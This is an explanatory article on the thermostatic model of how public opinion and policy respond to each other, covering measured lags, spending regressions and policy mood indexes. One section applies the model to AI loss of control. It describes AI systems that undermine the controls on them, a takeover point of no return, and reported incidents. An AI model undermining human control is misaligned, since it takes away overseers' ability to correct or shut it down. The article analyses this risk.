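# How public opinion moves policy: thermostatic models, their measured lags, and what they imply for AI

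## The feedback loop between public opinion and policy

The thermostatic model is a political science theory of how public opinion and government policy affect each other over time. The public acts like a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and off once it is warm enough, and policymakers act like the furnace. When people think they have too little of some policy, they ask for more. The government supplies more, and demand falls as policy gets close to what people want. If the government goes too far, people start asking for less. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, gave the model its usual form for American opinion on government spending. Soroka and Wlezien later extended it to Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy*.

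The model is useful for estimating how soon a government will act on a change in what the public wants. When a government is slow, people usually live for some years with a policy that most of them dislike, and then the policy changes. But some mistakes can't be repaired, and many people who worry about advanced AI think that losing control of it could be one of them, in which case a late correction may not help at all.

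### A public that wants 100 units and has 80

Take defence spending, in arbitrary units. The public wants 100 and has 80. The amount it wants is its *preferred level*, P*, and current policy is P. The difference between the two is the public's *relative preference*, R:

R = P* − P

R starts at 20, so the public wants more. Suppose the government closes half of the gap each year.

| Year | Preferred level (P*) | Policy (P) | Relative preference (R) |
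|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| 2 | 100 | 95 | +5 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.5 | +2.5 |

By year 3, demand for more spending has nearly vanished, although the public's preferred level has not changed. If a hostile neighbour starts arming in year 4 and the preferred level jumps to 120, R rises to about 21, because policy has reached only about 99. The public now wants an increase as strongly as it did in year 0, even though the defence budget is much bigger. Because R depends on both the preferred level and policy, a pollster who sees it rise cannot tell from that alone whether the preferred level has risen or the government has cut spending.

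Pollsters nearly always ask about R ("are we spending too much, too little, or about the right amount?") rather than P*. Few people could name the right defence budget, and Wlezien writes that supposing they could "would border on the absurd". He assumes only that some people want more spending than others, ranks them in that order, and takes the median person's preference as the public's preferred level, P*.

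This also explains how the public as a whole can swing back and forth even when nobody's views change. A reader of *The Public Is a Thermostat*, a 2010 post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, objected that he had held the same views for decades, had always wanted more liberal policies, and did not change his mind whenever the government did something. Suppose five voters want 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130 units, and these preferences stay fixed. With policy at 80, four of them want more and one wants less. At 90, three want more and two want less, because the voter who wanted 85 now has too much. At 100, two want more, two want less, and one is content. The voter at 130 asks for more throughout, much like the blog's reader, while voters nearer the middle change their answers and so move the total.

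### What breaks when half of the loop is missing

The loop has two halves. In *public responsiveness*, the public adjusts its relative preference (R) after policy (P) changes, with R falling when P rises. In *policy responsiveness*, policy changes after opinion changes.

Without policy responsiveness, policy stays at 80 and R stays at 20. The public remains dissatisfied, but its complaints don't change policy.

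Without public responsiveness, policy can overshoot what people want. Suppose people pay no attention to what the government does and keep answering "too little" out of habit, so that R stays at 20. A government that follows the polls by adding half of the apparent gap each year raises policy from 80 to 90, then to 100, 110 and 120. Policy reaches the level people really want in year 2 but keeps rising because R never falls.

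Real politicians would probably stop following public opinion well before that. In *Degrees of democracy*, a working paper that preceded their book, Soroka and Wlezien (2004) argue that if the public does not notice policy, politicians have no electoral incentive to follow opinion. Even a conscientious politician who wants to do what people ask, regardless of the next election, would learn little from the polls. The public's responsiveness to policy therefore gives politicians both a reason to follow opinion and the information they need to do so.

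The thermostatic model assumes that voters pay attention to policy, whereas an older view among survey researchers is that they know and care rather little about it. Wlezien concedes that his model may seem far too stylised. Data are needed to test whether real publics behave this way, and the answer may differ from one policy to another.

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways public opinion can change policy. In *selection*, voters replace the people in office, and the new officials make different policy. In *anticipation*, officials already in office see where opinion is going and change policy before the next election, usually to keep their jobs. Anticipation can begin with the next poll, but selection has to wait for an election. If elections are held every four years, voters wait two years on average to act on a shift in opinion that happens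 at a random time.

Policy responsiveness differs from *congruence*, which is whether policy matches what the majority wants. In year 1 of the example, the government responded by raising spending by 10 units, but three of the five voters still want more, so policy is responsive without being congruent. Policy can also be congruent without being responsive. A government that never looks at polls may happen to set spending at 100 when the public wants 100, and will then leave it there when the public moves to 120. Responsiveness is the relevant measure of how fast policy follows opinion, because congruence at one point in time doesn't show how policy changes.

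The government's response also depends on *salience*, the importance of an issue to voters compared with other issues. People can want more of something without caring much about it. Soroka and Wlezien's working paper offers a simple way to model this, which is to multiply R by a number between 0 and 1. At a salience of 0.2, a gap of 20 units moves the government only as much as a gap of 4 units at full salience. A poll showing a large majority for a rule is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the government will adopt it.

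### Steering a government

The thermostatic model builds on earlier work by political scientists who borrowed ideas from engineering. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), Karl Deutsch pointed out that the word "government" comes from a Greek root for the art of the steersman. A steersman compares the ship's position with its course, turns the rudder, sees the result, and corrects again. Deutsch thought governments pursued their goals in the same way, using information about the results of each step to guide the next. In 1965, David Easton described politics as a system that turns inputs, such as the public's demands, into outputs, meaning binding decisions and the actions that carry them out. The outputs then affect the next round of inputs. Wlezien names both men as predecessors. He narrowed their very general scheme to answers to poll questions and decisions about budgets, both of which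 researchers can measure every year.

Deutsch's version is still the better one for thinking about speed. Sonja Powell's *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985), which tries to model the US Congress on his ideas, quotes the four quantities he thought decided whether a system reaches its target. The *load* is how far and how fast the target moves. The *lag* is the time between getting information about the target and acting on it. The *gain* is how much each correction changes, and the *lead* is how far ahead the system can predict where the target will be. More load or lag always makes the target harder to reach, while more lead always makes it easier. More gain helps up to a point, after which large corrections start to do harm.

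In the table above, the gain is one half and there is no lag, since the government acts on this year's gap. If it acts on last year's gap instead, spending goes from 80 to 90 to 100. The government should stop there, but it is still responding to last year's gap of 10 units, so spending rises to 105, stays there for another year, falls through 102.5 to 100, and then dips slightly below. The one-year lag makes spending overshoot 100 instead of approaching it smoothly. This is tolerable for defence, because the country overspends by a few units for a few years and then stops.

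### Where the time goes

The lag in a real government is the sum of several successive delays. Deutsch asked how long policymakers take to become aware of a new situation, how much longer they take to decide, how much time consultation adds, how long orders take to reach the people who must carry them out, and how long those people take to change their habits. His questions begin with the policymakers, so they leave out the earlier delays in a loop that starts with the public.

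If factories leak a solvent into drinking water, several things have to happen before public opinion can lead to cleaner water. People have to notice the problem, which could take a long time if illness appears years after exposure. Enough of them then have to want stricter rules than they wanted before, and the issue has to compete with others for a place on the legislative agenda. Legislators then have to pass a law, which may take effect only at a later date. A regulator may also need to write the detailed rules, and somebody has to enforce them. The time from the enactment of a rule until it binds and officials enforce it is the *implementation lag*. Finally, the factories have to change what they do.

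The response has six stages. If each took a year, a legislature that passed its bill in half the time would cut the six-year total by only six months. The vote may be a small part of the total, though people who want faster government tend to focus on it because it is the visible part.

Statistical work on the thermostat mostly covers the middle of this sequence. The equation in Soroka and Wlezien's working paper relates the change in spending in one fiscal year to the public's relative preference in the year before. It covers the period from when a poll picks up the demand to when the budget changes, which leaves out the time people took to notice the problem and whatever happens after the money moves. Budgets are also a favourable case because governments have to pass one every year, so spending never has to wait for a place on the agenda as a new regulation does.

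Wlezien notes that people may respond to a spending decision when they hear about it, or later, when the money reaches them and their towns. The gap between the two could be large for a regulation, which may not take effect until years after the law passes. If people react to the news, demand for action may fall on the day the law passes, and pressure to enforce the rule would fade just as officials are deciding how to enforce it.

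### Loss of control and the point of no return

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down advanced AI systems. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both systems that actively undermine the controls on them and cases in which people passively give control away.

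Definitions differ on whether loss of control is permanent. Charlotte Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found that the European one allows for recovery, whereas others, including Singapore's, describe a situation with no clear path back. They propose a scale on which a "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control is possible to contain but hard and perhaps very expensive, and a "strict" one is permanent, with human extinction as the example. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise bases its framework on whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible.

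The *point of no return* is the moment after which no decision by voters or governments could restore control. It need not coincide with loss of control. People might lose control of some systems and win it back at great expense, without ever reaching the point of no return, or they might pass that point before they lose control. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should plan around the date when they lose the ability to change the outcome, possibly years before any AI holds visible power. In one of his examples, which is wholly political, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to beat. He adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years, so a single date is a simplification.

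The date of the point of no return also depends on what tools people have. A government that already has the legal power to halt a dangerous AI system reaches that point later than one that would first have to pass a law, just as a car with good brakes passes its last safe stopping place later than a car with bad ones. The political lag therefore helps determine when the point of no return comes.

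When a mistake is reversible, the harm from delay adds up gradually. In the first example, policy is 20 units short of what the public wants in year 0, then 10, then 5, and so on, for a total of 40 unit-years. A government that closes a quarter of the gap each year, instead of half, leaves a total shortfall of 80 unit-years. People might reasonably be angry that the shortfall is twice as large, but both governments eventually reach the same policy.

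Now suppose the 100 units are safety measures, and that the damage is permanent unless at least 95 are in place by the end of year 1. Both governments miss the threshold, the bolder one with 90 and the slower one with 85, and it makes no difference that the bolder one would have reached 95 a year later. The systems scientist Donella Meadows argued in *Places to Intervene in a System*, an essay on the website of the AYE Conference, that a delay matters in relation to how fast the system being controlled is changing, and that where there is a threshold of irreversible damage, delay produces overshoot and collapse. The same two-year lag could be harmless for pensions but disastrous for something that changes completely in eighteen months.

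Another weakness of thermostatic feedback is that voters mostly react to what has already happened, which is too late if a failure is irreversible. The feedback loop can prevent such a failure only if smaller ones come first and people notice them. Some smaller failures have already happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out a warning scale on which corrective measures no longer work at level 5, and *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the same institute, put three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2. Incidents like these can set off a public response while humans still have control. Whether the response starts early enough depends on how long the later stages take. If the whole response takes six years, as in the solvent example, a warning five years before the point of no return comes too late.

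## Measuring public demand and testing whether it reacts to policy

Measuring how long the response takes requires a yearly figure for how much more or less of a policy people want. For American government spending, the usual source is the General Social Survey, which has asked respondents since 1973 whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defence, the environment and other purposes.

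Researchers turn the answers into *net support*, the percentage who say government does too little minus the percentage who say it does too much. If 45% say too little, 15% too much and 40% about right, net support is +30. If Congress then raises spending and the answers shift to 30%, 25% and 45%, net support falls to +5.

The subtraction leaves out everyone who answers "about right", but it can still detect shifts in their views. Between a quarter and a half of people choose this middle answer, depending on the programme and the year, and Wlezien points out that the median person is often among them. That person could answer "about right" for years while moving from almost wanting more to almost wanting less. Net support would fall during that time because other people, nearer the edges of the middle group, would change their answers.

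The net score loses some information. A country where 60% want more and 40% want less scores +20, and so does a country where 30% want more, 10% want less and everyone else is content. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025), in *What moves (spending) mood?*, note that wording matters too, since people respond quite differently to "assistance to the poor" than to "welfare". They add that respondents can ask for more of everything because they don't have to choose a tax to raise or a programme to cut. Changes over time in the answers to an identically worded question are therefore more informative than the level in any single year.

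### Combining questions that pollsters ask only now and then

The spending questions cover a handful of programmes. James Stimson's *policy mood* index draws on almost everything pollsters have asked about domestic policy. It measures how far Americans have wanted more or less government in each year since 1952.

Public mood is hard to track over time because pollsters change which questions they ask. Stimson (2017), in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*, used 154 questions to estimate mood over 65 years, but had data for only 3,308 of the 10,010 possible combinations of question and year. Pollsters did not ask about climate change in the 1950s, for example, and have not asked since then about the fear of domestic communists, the most prominent topic of 1950 to 1952. Averaging whatever questions were available would be misleading, because a year in which pollsters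 asked mainly about popular programmes would look like a liberal year.

Stimson solves this by comparing each question only with itself. For every question and year, he takes the liberal answers as a percentage of all liberal and conservative answers, then divides one year's percentage by another's. Suppose pollsters asked about health insurance in 2001 and 2002, and got 50% and then 55% liberal answers. They asked about business regulation in 2002 and 2003, and got 40% and then 36%. No question covers both 2001 and 2003, but 2002 links them. If 2003 is set to 100, then 2002 gets 111, because the liberal share on regulation was 40/36, or 1.11, times as high in 2002 as in 2003. The liberal share on health insurance was 50/55, or 0.91, times as high in 2001 as in 2002, so 2001 gets 0.91 times 111, or 101. Opinion was therefore about as liberal in 2003 as in 2001.

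With real data, each step averages over many questions. The algorithm works backwards from the last year, then forwards from the first, and averages the two paths. It smooths out jumps that look like sampling error. It also gives more weight to questions that move with the index, recalculating the weights until they stabilize. It then converts the result back into percentages, so a mood of 60 means that a typical question, after weighting, gets 60% liberal answers.

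To check the method, Stimson invented a series of opinions, generated five artificial questions from it with random sampling error, and tried to recover the original. The correlation between the estimate and the original was at least 0.98. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but he generated all five questions from the same series, so the test can't show that real Americans have a single mood. In real data, a common index typically explains less than 40% of the variation in the separate questions.

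Mood is therefore a poor substitute for a poll on a specific issue. Van Hauwaert and colleagues found that net support for even four fairly similar social programmes had an average correlation of only 0.55. A single shared factor left 28% of the variation in demand for environmental spending unexplained, and 57% for education.

### How demand can double when nobody changes their mind

All the spending questions, and many of the others that go into mood, measure the relative preference, R, but newspapers tend to report the results as if they measured the preferred level, P*. Tesler (2025), in *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood*, recalls headlines from Barack Obama's second term reporting that Americans were more conservative than they had been in decades. During Donald Trump's first term, other headlines reported a 60-year high in support for left-wing policy. The country's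 political philosophy is unlikely to have changed that fast.

Poll answers can shift sharply even when voters' views are fixed. Voters change their answers when policy moves, as the five voters did over the defence budget, and a new governing party can move policy a long way. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues imagine a country where a third of voters are to the left of both parties, a third are between them, and a third are to the right of both. When the left party governs, only the left-hand third want government to do more. When the right party takes over, the middle third join them, and the share wanting more jumps from 33% to 67%. The increase would disappear as soon as the left party returned, so campaigners would be wrong to treat it as a lasting change in voters' views.

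Public demand can also rise while polls stay flat, and people can misread those polls as showing that nobody wants anything new. If P* and P both rise by 20 units, R stays the same, even though the public wants much more than before. Something like this seems to have happened in American social policy. Van Hauwaert and colleagues conclude that the preferred level of social spending rose substantially between 1976 and 2019 as the economy grew, and actual spending rose with it.

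One way to reduce the problem is to leave out questions that refer to current policy. The political scientists Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw built an index this way, and Stimson found that it correlated with his at 0.78 from 1992 to 2012. He takes this as a sign that both indexes measure the same thing. They overlap a lot, but a correlation of 0.78 leaves nearly 40% of the variation in each unexplained by the other.

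### Wlezien's equation

A test of the thermostat has to separate changes in what people want from changes in what they have. Since R = P* − P in every year, subtracting last year's values from this year's gives the thermostatic equation, in which Δ means the change since the previous year:

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

If a foreign threat raises the preferred level by 15 units in a year when policy rises by 10, R rises by 5. Someone who looked only at spending and polls would conclude that voters had ignored the spending increase or even been encouraged by it.

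None of the three quantities comes in the same units. R is in percentage points of net support, P is in dollars, and nobody observes P* at all. Wlezien therefore estimates a regression of this form:

ΔR = a + b₁ΔU + b₂ΔP + e

U is a measurable quantity that should move with the preferred level. The intercept, a, is the average yearly drift in R when neither U nor P changes, and e is everything the equation leaves out. If the variables were measured in the same units, b₁ would be 1 and b₂ would be −1. Otherwise, the theory predicts only that b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative. If people don't notice what government does, b₂ should be about zero.

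Causation may also run the other way, since governments may spend more when people want more. That would make R and P rise together, which would push b₂ upwards and obscure the public's negative response to policy. Wlezien argues that reverse causation therefore can't explain a negative b₂.

The choice of U is a more serious weakness because the results depend on it. Van Hauwaert and colleagues used gross domestic product (GDP) as a stand-in for the public's preferred level of social spending. When they left it out, the estimated effect of spending on demand changed from negative to slightly positive. As the country got richer, people wanted more social spending and got more, so without GDP in the equation, getting more appears to have made them want more.

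### Defence and social spending, 1977 to 1991

Wlezien measured policy by appropriations, the sums that Congress authorises for each fiscal year, and took the yearly percentage change after inflation. Good figures for social programmes began in 1976, so his main tests cover 1977 to 1991. That gives 15 yearly changes for defence and 75 across five social areas: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare.

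For defence, he assumed that the preferred level followed the Soviet threat. He measured that threat using surveys that asked Americans to rate Russia from −5 to +5, subtracting the percentage who liked it from the percentage who disliked it. For social spending, he used expectations about the economy over the next five years, because earlier research had found that Americans want more from government when they feel optimistic.

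The defence estimate was:

change in net support = 11.53 + 0.66 × (this year's change in dislike of the Soviet Union) + 0.60 × (last year's change in dislike) − 2.70 × (percentage rise in real appropriations)

A 1% real rise in defence appropriations lowered net support for defence spending by 2.70 points. The standard error was 0.41, less than a sixth of the effect, and the equation explains 84% of the variation. The series covers only fifteen years, but Ronald Reagan's military build-up doesn't seem to account for the whole result. When Wlezien removed 1981 and 1982, the years when appropriations rose fastest, the estimate was still −2.46. Adding 1974 to 1976 gave −2.26.

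If feelings about the Soviet Union stay the same, the equation predicts the following:

| Real change in defence appropriations | Change in net support that year |
|---|---|
| −5% | +25.0 points |
| 0% | +11.5 points |
| +2% | +6.1 points |
| +4.3% | about 0 |
| +10% | −15.5 points |

Demand holds steady when spending grows by about 4.3% a year, the rate at which 2.70 times growth equals 11.53. A government that raised real defence spending by 2% every year would face growing demand for more, even though each budget was the biggest yet. Wlezien suggests that people may want more spending as their incomes rise. This rise in demand can't continue indefinitely, because net support can't exceed 100, and under a frozen budget net support would go from zero to 100 in about nine years. The 4.3% is therefore best read as an average for the last part of the Cold War.

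In the same equation, a 20-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union in one year raises net support for defence by 13.2 points that year and 12 the next. To cancel the total of about 25 points, Congress would have to add roughly 9.3% to real appropriations on top of the usual 4.3% a year.

Net support responded much less to social spending than to defence spending. When Wlezien matched each social area with its own appropriations, the combined effect was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, and only welfare showed a reliable response of its own. When he used total appropriations for all five areas instead, the effect was −0.18, with a standard error of 0.04. A 10% rise in total social spending lowered net support in each area by 1.8 points, compared with a 27-point drop in net support for defence after a 10% rise in defence spending.

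He attributes the difference to information. Most people probably heard that Reagan was cutting "social programs", but few would have known what happened to the budget for big cities. Better-educated people also responded more strongly than others to social appropriations, while the response to defence was similar at all levels of education. This would be expected if news about defence reached nearly everyone and news about social budgets did not.

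Van Hauwaert and colleagues tested education, the environment, health and welfare together over 1976 to 2019 and again found that people reacted to total social spending. Once they accounted for the total, spending in the particular area had no reliable effect, though there were hints of one for welfare. This suggests that moving money from health to the environment wouldn't reduce demand for environmental spending much.

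Demand for one policy can also fall because another has become more urgent. In Wlezien's data, when fear of the Soviet Union raised net support for defence by 10 points, net support for social programmes fell by about 1 point. Changes in demand for social spending had no such effect on support for defence.

### People react when Congress decides

An appropriation is permission to spend money, which becomes an *outlay* when it leaves the Treasury. Congress may appropriate money for a warship in one year, and the navy may spend it over the next several. Wlezien found that people reacted to appropriations and showed no separate reaction to outlays or to the sums that presidents had requested, presumably because Congress's decision was what made the news. This makes it more likely that pressure to enforce a new regulation also fades once the law has passed.

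The public also reacts quickly. The federal fiscal year begins in October, and Congress usually settles the budget around then. By December, polls on defence already showed most of the response that the General Social Survey measured the following spring.

Averaging polls over a calendar year can hide the public's reaction to policy. In 1992 the political scientists Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett reported that the American public did not adjust to defence spending. Wlezien argues that this was partly because they averaged all the polls from each calendar year. Suppose that net support for more spending is +20 until Congress votes for a large increase in October, and 0 afterwards. Polls in March, June, September and December average +15. If the previous year's average was +20, the analyst records a fall of only 5 points in the year of the decision instead of 20. The other 15 points appear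 in the next year's average, when Congress may be making a different spending decision. Wlezien adds that averaging also makes government look more responsive to the public than it is.

### How people find out what government has done

Few voters could say whether defence appropriations rose last year after inflation, let alone by how much. If the public still behaves as though it knew, people must be getting the information in some simpler form.

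Wlezien and Soroka (2024), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, measured news coverage by counting sentences in 17 American newspapers that mention a policy area, spending, and an increase or decrease. The "media policy signal" for each year is the number of sentences about increases minus the number about decreases. They compared it with appropriations and net support for spending on defence, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. The survey of public support takes place in the spring and budget decisions usually come in the autumn, so they could tell which came first.

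When appropriations rose, net support was lower the following spring, as the thermostatic model predicts. Newspaper coverage in the second half of the fiscal year also tended to follow budget decisions, which would let people learn of them. The estimate for coverage was less certain, at a little under twice its standard error.

Coverage also had an effect in the opposite direction. For a given change in appropriations, more news about spending increases was followed by *higher* net support. This makes sense because newspapers print arguments that government ought to spend more as well as reports that it has. People can learn from the news that policy has changed, but the news can also raise the level of spending they prefer. These two effects may partly cancel out in an analysis that doesn't separate them.

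In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien argue that the signal reaches the public as a whole and not just its best-informed members. This agrees with Wlezien's 1995 results for defence but is harder to reconcile with the differences by education he found then for social programmes.

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, think that even this account assumes too much of voters. In their "implied thermostat", people infer which way policy is going from knowing only that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans less, and which party holds the White House. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 relied on private insurers, resembled a plan by the Republican Mitt Romney in Massachusetts, and took its central requirement from the conservative Heritage Foundation. Americans still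 saw it as decidedly liberal, according to Atkinson and colleagues, because Obama championed it and almost all the votes for it came from Democrats.

The inference is usually right, so the two versions of the thermostat often predict the same thing. Their predictions differ when a president talks about a policy but gets nothing done. People who react to appropriations would keep asking for more, while people who react to the president's party would start to lose interest. Coggins and colleagues say that a thermostatic response appears even when governments are not acting. This is a problem for anyone relying on public pressure, because the pressure could fade before it achieved anything.

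People seem to react to both spending and the president's party. Van Hauwaert and colleagues estimated that an extra $100 billion of social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support across the four areas by about 2.4 points that year. The estimate fell only to 2.1 points when they added the president's party to the equation. Having a Democrat in the White House lowered net support by a further 3.1 points, about as much as $146 billion of spending would. Wlezien found in 1995 that the president's party could not account for the response to appropriations, but later studies that do find an effect of party suggest that it has become a more important cue since then.

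### Issues on which the thermostat fails

Public demand doesn't react reliably to policy in every area, even for spending. Wlezien found no reliable response to appropriations for crime, foreign aid or space exploration. He thought people cared less about these areas and so learned less about them.

Coggins and colleagues offer a different explanation and test it on far more issues. They sorted 364 survey questions, asked 7,693 times in total, into 66 mood series on topics such as taxation, gun control and public lands. For each series, they took the yearly change in the percentage of liberal answers and reversed its sign in years with a Republican president. A negative average then means opinion tends to move away from the president's party.

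On *partisan* issues, where the two parties regularly take opposite sides, 20 of 21 series had negative averages, and about half of them were statistically significant. Opinion on taxation moved away from the president's party by 0.69 points a year, or about 5.5 points over two full terms. The figure was 0.48 points a year for health and 0.41 for the regulation of business. Only opinion on trade unions did not move in the expected direction. Some series overlap heavily, such as health and healthcare reform, so the 21 are not independent tests, but the result is still too consistent to attribute to chance.

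*Nonpartisan* issues, on which the parties usually agree or only occasionally take sides, showed no such pattern. Four of ten series had negative averages, none of them significant. The series included Social Security, education, crime prevention and NASA. If the parties don't take regular and opposing positions on AI, this account gives little reason to expect demand for AI regulation to rise and fall with changes of president.

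On *cultural-shift* issues, opinion moves in one direction for decades. Support for equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people has grown under presidents of both parties. Atkinson and colleagues attribute this to people changing their minds and to younger generations replacing older ones. In the equation, P* rises enough to outweigh any reaction to policy. A campaign that achieves this kind of change is less at risk from the next election than one that benefits from a swing in R.

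The two explanations for failure make different predictions about issues that are important but not partisan. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien expected people to respond on any issue they cared enough about. Coggins and colleagues reply that Americans plainly care about crime and Social Security, yet show no thermostatic response to the party in power on either. That is a fair point, but their test measures only responses to the president's party. If people responded to actual decisions on Social Security, and those decisions had little to do with which party was in office, the test would not detect that response. Coggins and colleagues also decided which issues counted as partisan, a classification they describe as partly subjective.

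The simplest version of the implied thermostat fits recent history poorly. Opinion should have moved right under Joe Biden, and on immigration it did. But Tesler reports that mood stayed close to its most liberal level throughout Biden's term, and that in 2024 support for expanding government services was the highest since the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, began asking about it in 1982. Tesler's explanation is that Republicans mostly attacked Biden over cultural issues such as immigration and left his fairly popular spending laws alone. If so, voters may need to hear the other party object before they think government has gone too far.

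### Other countries

Most of the figures so far are for the United States. Soroka and Wlezien ran the same kind of test on defence and social spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that the public responded thermostatically in all three, though the strength of the response varied between countries and policies.

Researchers have since applied the model to other places and subjects. Bartle, Bosch and Orriols (2020), in *The policy mood in Spain*, found a thermostatic response in Spanish opinion from 1978 to 2017. Van Hauwaert (2023), in *Immigration as a thermostat?*, found that demand responded to changes in immigration policy across Western Europe. This matters because immigration rules, unlike budgets, have no obvious yearly total for people to follow. *In the Mood for Democracy* extends the idea to democracy, where the model predicts that people will demand democratic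 rights when these are scarce and value them less once they have them.

Scholars have also built mood indexes for France, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Uruguay and several other countries. But a national mood does not prove that the public is responding thermostatically to policy, because opinions on different issues could move together for other reasons. Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin tried to separate these reasons, but only for American social spending. They found that GDP, total social spending and the president's party together explained between 50% and 58% of the changes in net support over time, with the economy and spending mattering somewhat more than party. Part of the apparent reaction to government is therefore a reaction to the economy.

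Public demand can be harder to interpret when levels of government share responsibility, as in Canada, where both the federal government and the provinces spend money on welfare. Wlezien and Soroka (2010) found that changes in provincial spending affected people's demand for *federal* welfare spending just as much as changes in federal spending did. If Ottawa raises welfare spending while the provinces cut theirs by the same amount, demand for federal spending will not fall, even though the federal government has done what people asked.

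## Testing whether policy reacts to the public

The other half of the loop is the government's response to the public. Researchers test it by checking whether policy moves after public demand does, and in the direction people wanted. This is harder than measuring opinion because governments act in many ways, and because a new policy may result more from a change of governing party than from public opinion.

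### Putting a number on policy

Spending is the easiest kind of policy to measure. The best figures are appropriations, since legislators choose them directly, but Soroka and Wlezien could not get them for Britain and Canada, so their three-country comparison uses outlays, the money actually spent. Outlays include changes that no politician chose or foresaw, which probably makes a response to opinion harder to detect.

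Budgets are an incomplete measure of policy because many policies, such as a ban on a pesticide, cost the government almost nothing. Roll-call votes, in which legislators vote by name, cover a much wider range of subjects, and researchers can score how liberal or conservative a chamber's votes were each year. But a chamber can vote for liberal bills all year without any of them becoming law.

Counting laws avoids that problem. The political scientist David Mayhew compiled a list of the important laws passed by each two-year Congress. *Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (Erikson 2012) describes an index built from this list, the number of liberal laws minus the number of conservative ones. The average Congress scores about +5. Because each law changes policy, the index measures the change in policy, ΔP, not its level. It also counts every law equally, so the creation of Medicare adds one point,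 the same as a much smaller liberal reform.

Researchers can score court decisions as liberal or conservative. But the US Supreme Court chooses most of its own cases, so its score can change when the justices take different cases, even if their views stay the same.

### Whether policy moves in the right direction

The simplest test is whether policy moves in the same direction as opinion, regardless of how far. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979. They identified 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly on a repeated poll question, and tracked policy up to a year after the last poll. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and didn't change in 33%. When policy did change, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time,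 compared with the half expected by chance.

Policy matched opinion more closely when opinion shifts were large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against assuming that American government responds to the public everywhere. Their one-year limit makes government look less responsive than it is, because a law passed three years after the polls moved would count as no response.

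Alan Monroe ran a stricter test. He took issues on which people had said whether they wanted policy to change, then checked whether it did. In *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens (2012) reports that Monroe found only modest agreement between public preferences and policy for the 1960s and 1970s, and less for the 1980s and 1990s.

The two tests can give different results for the same country. Suppose support for a stricter gun law rises from 55% to 65% and nothing happens for ten years. Support then falls back to 55%, and the legislature slightly loosens the existing law. Monroe's method counts this as a failure, because a majority wanted stricter rules throughout and got looser ones. Page and Shapiro's method counts no response to the rise in support and a correct response to the fall. Their test is more relevant for estimating how policy moves when opinion moves, but it can count a policy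 change as responsive even when most people wanted the opposite.

### The budget equation

To estimate how far policy moves, and to separate the effect of opinion from that of the party in power, researchers use a regression of this form:

ΔPₜ = a + b₁Rₜ₋₁ + b₂Zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

ΔPₜ is the change in policy in year t. Rₜ₋₁ is the public's relative preference the year before, usually measured by net support, and Zₜ₋₁ is the party in control. The intercept, a, is the change that would happen anyway, and eₜ is everything the equation leaves out. If b₁ is positive, policy follows opinion even when the same party stays in office.

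The equation relates the *change* in policy to the *level* of demand. A thermostat works the same way, running the furnace for as long as the room is too cold. In the first year of the earlier defence example, demand (R) fell from 20 to 10, and in the second the government still added 5 units. Someone who compared the change in spending with the change in demand would see spending rise as demand fell, and might wrongly conclude that the government was defying the public.

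Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*, fitted the equation to American defence appropriations from the 1970s to the early 1990s:

percentage change in real appropriations = −3.15 + 10.26 × (1 if the president is a Republican) + 0.35 × (last year's net support)

Each extra point of net support raised appropriations by about a third of a percent. The equation gives these predictions:

| Net support the year before | Change under a Democratic president | Change under a Republican president |
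|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10.2% | +0.1% |
| 0 | −3.2% | +7.1% |
| +20 | +3.9% | +14.1% |
| +40 | +10.9% | +21.1% |

Replacing a Democratic president with a Republican has the same effect on spending as a 29-point rise in net support (10.26 divided by 0.35). A Republican president also raises spending faster in every year of the term, which could hardly continue if the public did not react. As the budget grows, net support falls, and this holds down later increases.

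Together, the two halves of the loop imply that net support for more defence spending need not settle at zero, even if government responds to every change in opinion. In these estimates, the public's preferred defence budget grew by about 3.7% a year. For spending to grow that fast, net support has to be about +20 under a Democratic president and about −10 under a Republican. If either party stayed in office indefinitely, spending would grow as fast as the preferred budget, but the public would keep wanting more under Democrats and less under Republicans.

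The response weakened slightly when public demand was extreme. Leaving out 1981 to 1983, the years around Ronald Reagan's military build-up, made the estimated effect of opinion a little larger. A straight-line equation may therefore overstate how much government would respond to a very large swing in opinion.

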